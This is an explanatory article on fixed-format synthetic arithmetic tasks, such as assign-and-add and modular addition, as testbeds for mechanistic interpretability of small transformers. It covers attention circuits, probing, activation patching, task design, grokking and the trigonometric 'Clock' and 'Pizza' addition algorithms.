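# Fixed-format synthetic arithmetic tasks as testbeds for how transformers compute

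## What fixed-format arithmetic tasks are, and what a reader needs to know about transformers

A fixed-format arithmetic task is a family of computer-generated problems in which a template sets the order and the role of every symbol. Researchers train small transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies large language models, on such problems and then take the trained network apart to find out how it calculates. One problem of this kind reads:

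`c 1 f 17 + f 19 =`

The first four symbols assign 1 to c and 17 to f. The plus sign starts the question, the next two symbols are the operands, and the equals sign marks where the network must output the answer, 36. The network has to find the value of f among the assignments, ignore c, and add 17 to 19.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a network on slightly longer problems with the same format. Their sums wrap around at 59, as hours do at twelve, which is called modular addition. If f were 53, the answer would be 72 − 59 = 13. A slot is a position in the template with a set role. The first operand slot holds f here, but it could hold a plain number in another problem.

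A natural task, by contrast, is a problem as people pose it, in ordinary language or code. The same sum could be worded in countless ways, and nobody could list the intermediate results a solver must compute. The program that writes a fixed-format problem also has the value of f, the two numbers to add and the answer. The addition table has 59 × 59 = 3,481 entries, few enough to check one by one. Some families are far too big for that, but the program still has every intermediate value for each problem it writes.

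### From symbols to an answer

The network receives the problem as a sequence of tokens, the units it treats as indivisible. Each letter, number and sign is one token here, so 17 is a single symbol, not a 1 followed by a 7. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, in this network a list of 128 numbers, and a second table adds a vector for the token's position. The entries in both tables start out random and training adjusts them, so at first the vector for 17 is no closer to the vector for 18 than to the vector for f.

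From there on, each position keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no computing itself and keeps what one layer writes until another layer removes it.

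A network with embeddings and a read-out but no layers in between would give the same answer to every problem. The answer is read from the vector at the equals sign, which at first encodes only that the token is an equals sign and that it is in the last position. Information from f, 17 and 19 must reach that position, and attention heads move it there.

A head does two separable things. It settles which positions to read from, and it settles what to copy from them. For a reading position i and a source position j, with residual vectors x_i and x_j, the head first computes a score:

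`score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)`

A softmax, a function that makes numbers positive and scales them to add up to one, turns the scores for all permitted source positions into weights A(i, j). The head then adds this to the residual stream at position i:

`output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j`

The head learns the four W matrices. W_Q and W_K make up its QK circuit, which determines where it reads, and W_O and W_V make up its OV circuit, which determines what it copies. Combining each circuit of a first-layer head with the embedding table, and the OV circuit also with the final read-out, gives a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. For a language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, Elhage and colleagues put a single OV table at roughly 2.5 billion entries. The network of Exoo and colleagues needs only 74 tokens (59 numbers, 12 letters, a plus sign, an equals sign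 and a padding token), so the same table would have 5,476 entries, few enough for a person to look at all of them.

"Permitted" source positions are those at or before the reading position. This restriction, called causal masking, exists because language models learn by predicting the next token and could otherwise look at that token directly. In the example, the token 17 can read the f on its left but not vice versa, so any information linking the two has to be stored at 17 or further to the right.

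Exoo and colleagues used a network with two layers and one head per layer. They found that in the example, the 17 position attends to the f before it in the first layer, so its residual stream holds both its own value and the letter it belongs to. In the same layer, the equals sign attends to the two operand slots, f and 19. In the second layer, the QK circuit matches the f stored at the equals sign with the f stored at 17, and the OV circuit copies both 17 and 19 to the equals sign.

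The equals sign then holds a mixture of a vector for 17 and a vector for 19. Adding these vectors is not the same as adding the numbers they represent, especially when the sum wraps around. The OV circuit can only transform vectors linearly and mix them, so the step to 36 is left to the MLP, the non-linear layer that works on each position separately. This MLP has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 entries in the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and writes the result back along its own direction. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their analysis because they had made so little progress in understanding them, and called this a major weakness of their work. Arithmetic tasks make the MLP easier to study because we can state exactly what it has to compute.

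Finally, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at the equals sign into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A second softmax converts the logits to probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the network's answer. Training compares the probabilities with the correct token and adjusts all the matrices a little, many thousands of times. The training data contain answers but no method, so the network learned to look up first and add afterwards without being shown that order.

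### Testing a claimed mechanism

An explanation like this one is a claim about a circuit, a subset of the network's components that carries out a given behaviour. (In "QK circuit" and "OV circuit", the word has a narrower meaning and refers to one half of a single attention head.) Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that researchers usually claim to have found a sufficient subset, not the smallest one. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how much of the full network's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Most of the evidence for circuits comes from three tools.

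The first is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a frozen network's activations, the vectors the network computes on a given input. Exoo and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the network's output from activations before and after the last MLP. The probes failed before the MLP and succeeded after it. This fits the account above, in which the activations before the MLP contain both operands but do not yet contain their sum in a form that a linear classifier can read.

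Probes have a well-known weakness, which is that they can recover quantities the network itself doesn't compute. Arithmetic shows this better than language does because we can say for certain which quantities a solution needs. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a network to compute a² + b, wrapping around at 113. This task requires a² but not b², yet ordinary probes read b² from the network with 100% accuracy throughout training. The probes were computing b² themselves from b, which the task does require and which is present at the network's last position. A classifier that can tell the 113 values of b apart can learn to attach any label to each of them, including its square. When Lepori and colleagues instead searched for a part of the network whose own output sorted the inputs by b², they reached 54.9%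 accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

So a probe shows that information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To find out, researchers have to intervene by changing something inside the network and observing the output.

Ablation is the bluntest kind of intervention. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over the data set, and checks how the network's performance changes. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. A drawback of both versions is that they remove everything the component carried at once. Lepori and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used a method that erases all linearly readable information about a chosen quantity. Erasing b² lowered accuracy even though the network did not rely on b², because the method could not erase b² without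 also erasing b. A drop in accuracy therefore shows only that the network used something the intervention removed, and the intervention may remove more than the researcher intended.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces an activation with its value from a different input. *PatchLens* (2026), a presentation of these techniques for non-experts, counts two prompts and three runs of the network. For the example, the source prompt could be the problem as given, with the answer 36, and the target prompt the same problem with f set to 23, with the answer 42:

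1. Run the source prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the target prompt and note the logits for 36 and 42.
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite one activation, at one layer and one position, with the saved one.

If the logit for 36 now rises at the expense of 42, that activation carried the difference between 17 and 23, and later components acted on it. Everything the two prompts share, such as the plus sign or the value of c, drops out of the comparison. Repeating the third run for every layer and position gives a map of where the value of f travels. If the network works as described above, patching the residual stream at the position of the assigned number should flip the answer only before the second attention layer, while patching it at the equals sign should flip the answer only after that layer.

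Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, used patching to find which of a network's 32 heads was responsible for copying. The network often answers by copying because the same equation has already appeared in the input. They took each head's activation from an input where copying works, patched it into an input where copying is impossible, and measured how much the probability of the copied answer rose. One head raised it by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. A probe on that head could have shown at most that the answer was readable from its activation, not that the head affected the output.

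The direction of a patch determines what it tests. What Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising puts activations from a correct run into a corrupted one, to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Noising puts activations from a corrupted run into a correct one, to test whether the activations they replace are necessary. Suppose the correct problem is 17 + 19 = 36 and the corrupted one is 23 + 30 = 53. Restoring only the 17 yields 17 + 30 = 47, so a researcher watching the logit for 36 would wrongly conclude that the patched activation has no role. Noising would reveal its role, because a wrong value for either operand is enough to spoil a correct run. Denoising works better when components are redundant. Language models sometimes contain backup heads that take over when the usual head fails, so knocking out one head can seem to do little harm. In one case that Heimersheim and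 Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Patching results apply only to the kind of prompts used to produce them, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. This is a minor limitation within a fixed-format task, because the researcher can sample from the whole family of prompts or even test every one. Patching results from that task are not evidence of how the model computes the same sum when it is posed in a sentence.

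### The main families of tasks

Tests on copying, sorting and adding random sequences predate the transformer and served mainly to compare network designs. Today's task families go back to three papers. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) gave an existing language model questions from a single template ("What is 52 plus 148?") and varied only how the numbers were written (as ordinary numerals, spaced digits or words), which strongly affected accuracy. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) took small tables of one operation, a ∘ b = c, gave every element its own token, hid part of each table, and had a two-layer transformer fill in the gaps. Later that year, in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022) introduced chained assignments. In their task, Learning Equality and Group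 Operations (LEGO), each variable is plus or minus another, the clauses come in shuffled order, and the network must give the value of every variable. They invented a task because researchers have little control over the hundreds of billions of words used to train a large model.

Work on all three lines continues. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) treats LEGO formally, as the problem of tracking a state through a series of actions, and *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) uses it to study whether transformers can exploit structure that recurs across problems. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) added distractors, which are chains of assignments that don't affect the answer. The network has to follow the relevant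 chain, which is up to four steps deep. Todd and colleagues removed the fixed meaning of the symbols. They reassign the letters for every input, and the network has to work out from sample equations how each letter behaves.

| Family | Example | Answer | What the network must do | Studied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation on a fixed set of numbers | 52 + 61 = (wrapping at 97) | 16 | Complete a table from part of its entries | Power and colleagues |
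| Chains of assignments | d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1 | a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1 | Put the steps in order and follow them | Zhang and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| Assignments plus an operator | c 1 f 17 + f 19 = | 36 | Look up a value, then calculate with it | Exoo and colleagues |
| Symbols whose meaning must be inferred | dc = c, cl = p, dp = | p | Notice that d leaves other symbols unchanged | Todd and colleagues |
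| Numbers written in digits | What is 52 plus 148? | 200 | Line up the digits and carry | Nogueira and colleagues |

The first family also produced the finding that made these tasks widely known. Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did hardly better than guessing until about 100,000 steps, then climbed to near-perfect accuracy by about a million. They used the name grokking for generalisation that appears long after the network has memorised its training examples. They chose the settings for that run to show how late generalisation can come, and the delay was typical only when the training set was close to the smallest that worked at all. With more data, accuracy on the training and held-out examples rose more or less together.

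In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition and found that grokking is gradual inside the network, though it looks sudden from outside. A general mechanism grows while the memorised answers still dominate, and the memorised part then fades. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. They traced the delay in generalisation to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the overall size of the network's weights.

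## How such a task is designed, token by token

Power and colleagues used about the shortest layout possible: an operand, an operator, a second operand, an equals sign and then the answer. Exoo and colleagues also need room for assignments, so their problems take 16 tokens, at positions 0 to 15, and the answer follows. These are the three sample problems they print, with a dot for padding, a filler token that has no meaning in the problem:

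```
position   0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15   answer

first      .  .  .  .  c  1  .  f 17  a 42  .  +  f 19  =   36
second     b  2  .  g  8  .  c 53  .  .  e 14  + 17 32  =   49
third      a  3  c 58  .  d 19  f  6  b 47  .  +  b  f  =   53
```

Positions 0 to 11 hold the assignments, with padding in any left over. Each assignment is two tokens, a letter and its number, with no equals sign between them. The plus sign is always at position 12, the operands at 13 and 14, and the equals sign at 15.

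The first problem has the same sum as the earlier example. The f at position 13 also appears at position 7, followed by 17, so the answer is 17 + 19 = 36. In the second problem, both operands are numbers, so the answer is 17 + 32 = 49 and all four assignments are irrelevant. In the third, both operands are letters; b is 47 and f is 6, so the answer is 53. Exoo and colleagues sort problems by how many operands are letters (none, one or two) and measure accuracy separately for each group. A network that fails only when an operand is a letter can add but has trouble looking up values.

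### Reasons for the layout

Every number from 0 to 58 is a single token, and so is every answer. The network therefore answers each problem with one set of logits at one position, and an explanation only has to account for those logits. If numbers were split into digits, it would have to cover several positions. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) analyzes a network that adds five-digit numbers and produces the six digits of the answer at six different positions, each with its own calculation.

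Giving each number its own token also hides the order of the numbers from the network, because the token vectors start out random. If the generator relabelled all 59 numbers using a fixed scrambled list, the network would face the same learning problem. So if a trained network arranges its numbers in order, it learned that order from the sums.

Wrapping at 59 keeps the answers within the same 59 tokens as the operands, where ordinary sums would run up to 116. It also stops a network from gaining a little by favouring middling answers. In ordinary addition, 59 of the 3,481 operand pairs add up to 58 but only one adds up to 0, whereas with wrapping every answer belongs to exactly 59 pairs. If the generator draws the numbers evenly, a network that has read only one operand can do no better than guess, because the other operand can still lead to any of the 59 results.

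There are far too many possible problems to list. Three assignments with different letters can be placed and filled in about 23 billion ways, not counting the choice of question. But the answer depends only on the two numbers being added, so Exoo and colleagues could isolate the part of the network that adds and run it on all 3,481 pairs. This gives an exact error rate for that part rather than an estimate from a sample.

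The plus sign comes before the operands because causal masking prevents each position from using later tokens. In the usual order, f + 19, the network would process f without any indication that a sum had begun. Putting the plus sign first also helps distinguish the operands from an assignment. In the first sample, the tokens at positions 13 and 14, `f 19`, look exactly like an assignment of 19 to f. The plus sign in front marks them as operands, although their position alone would be enough, since the plus sign never moves. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar order, with the tokens that name the functions placed before the symbols they apply to.

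Fixed slots let researchers compare attention across inputs. Position 13 holds the first operand in every problem, so a researcher can average the attention from the equals sign to position 13 over thousands of problems and get an interpretable result. In ordinary text, position 13 might hold a name in one passage and a verb in the next. Fixed positions are convenient but not necessary, as long as each token's role is known. Wu and colleagues work with programs in which the relevant lines can be almost anywhere, so they follow each program's chain of assignments to identify the tokens' roles and choose which positions to patch.

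Exoo and colleagues added random padding to prevent solutions that rely on absolute position. Without padding, the first assigned number would always be at position 1, the second at position 3, and so on. The padding varies the space between assignments from problem to problem. For example, the number assigned to c is at position 5 in the first sample, 7 in the second and 3 in the third.

The irrelevant assignments are there for a similar reason. If f were the only letter with a value, the network could copy that value without comparing letters. With three assignments, copying a number without comparing letters would be right about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues say they include distractor chains in their programs for the same reason, to rule out simple pattern matching.

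### Which problems to leave out of training

Exoo and colleagues generate problems during training instead of drawing them from a fixed list, so the same 16-token sequence hardly ever appears twice. But there are so few different sums that each would recur many times, and a network could memorise the table. They therefore remove about 30% of the operand pairs from training, which leaves roughly 2,400.

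A removed pair must be excluded in every form. If 1 + 3 is on the list, the generator may not produce it as plain numbers, as c + 3 when c is 1, or as 1 + c when c is 3. Otherwise the network could learn the answer from one form and repeat it in another, and its success would not be evidence that it can add.

This rule as they state it covers 1 + 3 but not 3 + 1. If they picked the removed pairs independently, about 70% of them still had their mirror image in the training data, with the same answer. Power and colleagues found that symmetric operations such as addition tend to need less training data than closely related asymmetric ones, and suspected that this is because a transformer can easily ignore the order of the operands. Mirror images could therefore explain some of the success on removed pairs. They can't explain most of it, because Exoo and colleagues also found that about a quarter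 of the pairs was enough training data for the network to generalise to the full table, and with that little data, roughly three out of four unseen pairs have no mirror image in the training set.

The other restriction bars certain letters from one of the two operand slots during training. The network might see b in 14 + b, for example, but never in b + 14. Testing it on b + 14 then shows whether it can look up a letter from a slot where that letter never appeared in training. A network that had learned a separate rule for each combination of letter and slot would fail.

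The paper is inconsistent about which letters are held out from each slot. The description of the data excludes a and b from the first slot and "a and a" from the second, which must be a misprint. The third sample has b in the first slot and is captioned as a test example for that reason, which agrees with the first half of the description. But a later passage on how the network develops during training describes b as held out from the second slot.

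This hardly matters for the overall results, which concern the barred letters as a group, but it does matter for one finding in that later passage. The network failed on problems with b as the second operand until late in training, and Exoo and colleagues connect this failure to the absence of such problems from the training data. If b was barred only from the first slot, the network trained on those problems from the start, and the failure needs a different explanation.

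Training problems contain no removed pairs and no letters in barred slots. Some test sets contain removed pairs, and others contain letters in barred slots. Problems with two letters have separate test sets for one letter in a barred slot and for two. When a network fails, the researcher can then see which kind of novelty caused it.

Ramesh and colleagues took the idea of barred slots much further. Each of their problems lists five functions to apply in order to a sequence of six symbols. Each of the five positions has four functions of its own, and an identity function, which changes nothing, can go in any position, for a total of 21 functions. This allows 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations if every function stays in its own position, or 21⁵ (about 4.1 million) if functions can move freely. They tied functions to positions to imitate ordinary training data, where a skill may appear only in a narrow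 setting. They give the example of multiplication, which appears in web text mostly with numbers of one to three digits.

Their networks did not learn to apply functions out of place unless the training data contained some out-of-place examples, and with 100 such combinations they learned to do so only partially. Exoo and colleagues' network, by contrast, handled barred letters well by the end of training. The tasks differ in many ways, but it seems especially relevant that most of the 12 letters in *Assign and Add* appear in both slots. Its training data therefore contain plenty of evidence that a letter's slot doesn't affect its value. There is no comparable evidence when functions always stay in their own places. The result of this kind of held-out test thus depends on both the network and the training data, and a network that passes with two or three letters barred might fail with all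 of them barred.

### Two other layouts

In *Assign and Add*, the operands are wherever the template puts them. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics*, marks them instead. Each input has 32 tokens. Between one and six of them are markers, no two side by side, and the token after each marker is a value to be added. Everything else is random filler that the network must ignore. The sums wrap at 8 or 16, depending on the experiment. A shortened example, with M as the marker and wrapping at 8, would be:

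```
5  M  3  2  7  M  6  1
```

The marked values are 3 and 6, and 3 + 6 = 9 wraps to 1. The network must find the relevant tokens among the irrelevant ones and add a varying number of terms, but there are no letters whose values it has to look up. Position helps little, because the values can appear almost anywhere. As in *Assign and Add*, partial solutions fail. If the values are drawn uniformly, a network that misses one marked value is left with all 8 (or 16) answers equally likely.

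The number of markers sets the difficulty of the task. When Xu raised it step by step from one to four during training, the network got worse at the shorter sums as it moved on to the longer ones. The network learned all four lengths when Xu mixed them from the start.

Xu studied how the weights change during training. In networks without MLPs, most of the change in each attention matrix was along three or four directions, out of the thousands available. The pattern did not hold in networks with MLPs. Xu also cautions that the task itself may favour simple geometry, since a sum has a linear structure. A layout chosen to make a calculation easy to study can also make its solution look simpler than solutions usually are. Xu leaves open whether anything similar happens in language modelling.

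Wu and colleagues' layout looks more like computer code. It has 16 lines of assignments and a final line with a query for the value of one variable. Each assignment line consists of four tokens: a letter, an equals sign, a letter or a single digit, and a line break. The difficulty lies in following the chains of assignments, since the task involves no addition.

The equals sign in each line adds no information, since it always stands in the same place, and Exoo and colleagues dropped theirs. It does make the problems readable as programs. The bigger difference is in how much the generator has to decide. In *Assign and Add*, it can draw letters and numbers more or less at random and still get a sensible problem. Random lines of code would mostly produce short chains, so Wu and colleagues had to steer the process:

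1. Each line gets a digit on its right-hand side with a probability of 30%, and otherwise a letter that already has a value. The first line always gets a digit, because no letter has a value yet.
2. When a line extends an existing chain, the generator chooses among the chains with a probability proportional to the cube of their length. A chain of three steps is thus 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one step.
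3. The generator picks the variable to ask about with the same weighting.
4. It then discards programs until answers that take one, two, three and four steps are equally common.

Wu and colleagues weighted the random sampling towards long chains so that the chains irrelevant to the question would be long too. If the longest chain in a program always led to the answer, the network could find the answer by following that chain, without using the question.

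### What a rigid template costs

The weighting that prevented this shortcut helped create another. A chain that starts early has more time to grow, and under a cubic rule a chain that is longer than the others tends to stay longer. The numbers at the root of long chains therefore tend to appear in the first lines, and the generator is more likely to ask about long chains. For a while during training, the network exploited this by answering with a number from the first or second line.

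A random test set doesn't expose such a shortcut. Wu and colleagues set aside 49,000 programs for testing, but the same generator produced them, so guessing an early line works as well there as in training. The shortcut became visible when they broke accuracy down by the line that held the answer. The restricted test sets of *Assign and Add* are better at exposing shortcuts because they deliberately break a regularity in the training data, but they only detect shortcuts that rely on regularities the designers thought of.

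Sampling problems uniformly does not necessarily stop a simple statistic of the input from predicting the label. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) examines a logic task in which the network gets a list of facts and rules and has to judge whether a statement follows from them. In all three of the paper's generators, including one that samples problems uniformly, the statement is more likely to follow when the problem contains more rules. Some of this correlation comes from the task itself, since more rules offer more ways to derive a statement, but its exact shape differs between generators. According to the paper, networks trained on problems from one generator failed on problems from another because they had learned to rely on the correlation in their training data, which was misleading on the new problems.

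Modular addition leaves unusually little room for shortcuts, because one operand alone gives no information about the answer. A network trained on *Assign and Add* therefore has little to gain from anything short of the real calculation. This is a good reason to use modular addition in an experiment, but also a reason for caution about the results, since few problems outside the laboratory have this property.

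A network can learn a task's template even when the task has no statistical cues. The padding in *Assign and Add* shifts the assignments, but the question always occupies the last four positions. Exoo and colleagues found that the equals sign locates its operands partly by position: in the first layer, it favours positions 13 and 14 whatever tokens they hold. This works on every problem the generator can produce. A network that finds its operands this way would probably fail to find them if the question moved a few places to the left, although the sum would be no harder. More padding between the plus sign and the equals sign would have tested this, but the operand slots would no longer line up across problems.

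The template also affects what counts as an explanation. To check that an assigned number attends to the letter just before it, Exoo and colleagues compared the attention scores for different distances. They left out the distance of two places because a letter never appears two places before an assigned number in their format, so the network doesn't have to score that case in any particular way. "Attends to the letter just before it" is accurate for these problems, but the network may not contain a rule that would still hold if letters could appear anywhere.

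One way to loosen the format is to put the arithmetic into words: "Ann has 17 apples and picks 19 more. How many does she have?" A program can produce thousands of these by swapping names, objects and numbers, while still recording the operands and the answer. Such problems are closer to what people write. But a small network trained only on this template would treat "apples" and "picks" as more fixed tokens, so the task would still have a fixed format, only with longer lines. The wording matters only if the network has learned some English, which in practice means using a pretrained large language model.

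A researcher who studies an already trained language model cannot control its training data, for example by removing 17 + 19. This problem led Zhang and colleagues to invent a task. Ramesh and colleagues chose synthetic data for a similar reason. With a language model, they could not tell whether it was combining skills or repeating memorised examples, or be sure that a prompt would elicit the skill they wanted to study.

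The computation also gets harder to trace. A name may take one token or three, which shifts everything after it. The word "picks" suggests addition before the second number appears, and "more" confirms it afterwards, so signs of the chosen operation may appear at several positions. Researchers can limit these problems by keeping the wording fixed and changing only the numbers, so that two prompts can be compared token by token. Each fixed wording is again a template, and researchers have to repeat the experiment with other wordings to learn whether the mechanism depends on the wording.

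## How transformers learn addition and multiplication on a fixed set of numbers

The simplest template contains only two numbers and an equals sign. Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on inputs of the form `a b =`, where a and b are numbers from 0 to 112, to output their sum modulo 113. The input has no plus sign because the operation never changes. The network grokked, so by the end of training it must have had a general method of adding. Nanda and colleagues found from the weights that this method uses trigonometry.

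### Adding by rotation

The numbers 0 to 6 can be spaced evenly around a clock face, so that one step is a turn of 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Adding 3 and 5 modulo 7 then means turning three steps from 0 and then five more. Because a full turn is seven steps and returns to 0, the eight steps end at 1, which is 8 modulo 7, without a separate operation to subtract 7.

A network can store an angle as a cosine and a sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Each number n becomes the pair

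`cos(wn), sin(wn)   where w = 2πk/P`

This pair is a Fourier feature, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. As n runs from 0 to P − 1, the point travels around the circle k times. Consecutive numbers are neighbours on the circle when k = 1 and two places apart when k = 2. The embedding table has a separate row for every number, so it can hold these values directly.

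The network then needs the cosine and sine of the combined angle. Two school identities supply them:

```
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
```

(The paper misprints the first product as cos(wa) cos(wa) when it first states the cosine identity, but a later section gives it correctly.) The products are the difficult part because adding vectors can't multiply one entry by another. The attention layer and the MLP compute them together, and researchers disagree about how the computation is divided.

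Finally, the network scores every candidate answer c:

`cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)`

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is linear and the matrices after the MLP can perform it. Cosine is largest at an angle of zero, so the c equal to a + b modulo P gets the highest score.

Take P = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1. The angles are 154.3 and 257.1 degrees, with cosines −0.901 and −0.223 and sines 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give

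```
cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62
sin(w(a+b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.78
```

which is the point at 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. These are the scores for all seven candidates, at each of the three frequencies that exist for P = 7:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
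| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to put 1 on top, but 0 and 2 are close behind at 0.62. Each frequency has different near misses, and they cancel when the network adds the scores. With all three, the right answer gets 3 and every rival gets −0.5. (There are only three because k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same cosines as 3, 2 and 1.)

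Using several frequencies matters more for larger moduli. At P = 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score only 0.0015 higher than the best wrong answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. That wrong answer differs from the right one by 16 rather than 1, because these frequencies scatter neighbouring numbers around the circle.

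### The evidence from one network

The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs). They applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Accuracy on the other 70% of pairs stayed low until about epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

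In the embedding table, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies, account for almost all of the map from the MLP's neurons to the logits, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

Nanda and colleagues then looked at what the MLP writes along those ten directions. For the cosine at frequency 14, they found

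`44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)`

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these nearly meet that requirement. The predicted wave explained 93% to 98% of the variance for each of the ten directions. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the 1.4 million logits across all inputs and candidates.

Good fits like these could still leave out something the network needs, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the network's computation and measured the loss. The loss is the error that training minimises, and it is zero when the right answer gets a probability of 1. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five frequencies cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions from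 the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

Nanda and colleagues also replaced individual neurons with formulas. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single frequency described the activations well, and substituting these polynomials for the real activations raised the loss by only 3%. No such polynomial described the other 79 neurons well. The detailed analysis covers a single network, but they report broadly similar results for other depths, moduli and amounts of training data. Exoo and colleagues found that a version of this circuit performs the addition in the *Assign and Add* network. Pretrained language models also contain periodic representations of numbers.

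### Watching the circuit grow

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could use checkpoints saved during training to measure when the circuit appeared. They defined two progress measures, quantities that track the growth of a mechanism during training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the logits, and it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing those five frequencies. The removal would barely affect a network that had only memorised the answers, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network has come to depend on the general method.

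The two measures divide the training run into three phases. The first, memorisation, lasts until about epoch 1,400. During this phase, excluded loss falls together with the ordinary training loss, so the network is fitting its examples without the five frequencies.

Circuit formation lasts from then until about epoch 9,400. Training loss stays close to zero and the loss on held-out pairs stays high, but excluded loss climbs throughout and restricted loss begins to fall. The network still gives the same answers to its training pairs but uses a different method to compute them.

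In the last phase, cleanup, the weights shrink sharply and the loss on held-out pairs collapses by about epoch 14,000. Weight decay explains the order of events because it favours small weights, and the trigonometric circuit fits the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other regularisation, the networks did not generalise.

Both measures require information about the finished network. Computing restricted loss at epoch 2,000, for example, requires knowing which frequencies the network will use at the end of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will come.

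The delay also depends on the architecture. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, tested two changes to a transformer, each made before training. One kept the residual stream at a fixed length and limited the size of the logits. The other fixed the attention weights so that the equals sign attended equally to all three positions. Either change alone removed the delay on addition and multiplication modulo 113, and accuracy on training and test pairs rose together from the start.

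The second change is more surprising because fixed attention can only average vectors. A head with ordinary attention can multiply because both its attention weights and the vectors it averages depend on a and b. Two of the four heads in the network of Nanda and colleagues computed something close to products of sines and cosines. A network with fixed attention must compute its products in another part of the network.

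### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks of both kinds to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the algorithm described above and concluded that networks with fixed attention use a different one, which they named "Pizza".

The Pizza starts with the same points on a circle but takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. The formula for the midpoint is

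`cos(w(a−b)/2) × ( cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2) )`

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum a + b. The factor in front depends on the difference a − b and is sometimes negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre, and each possible answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc.

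To read off the answer, the network has to treat both ends of the line alike and double the halved angle. Absolute values do both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The MLP's neurons output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, a function called ReLU, and two such neurons together make an absolute value. The score for candidate c comes out as

`|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))`

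The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. Modulo 7, the pairs 4 + 4, 0 + 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all add up to 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, while the Pizza at k = 1 gives it 1, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22 respectively. In the worst case, two numbers lie exactly opposite each other, as 1 and 7 do on a twelve-hour clock, and their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to every slice and so doesn't identify the answer.

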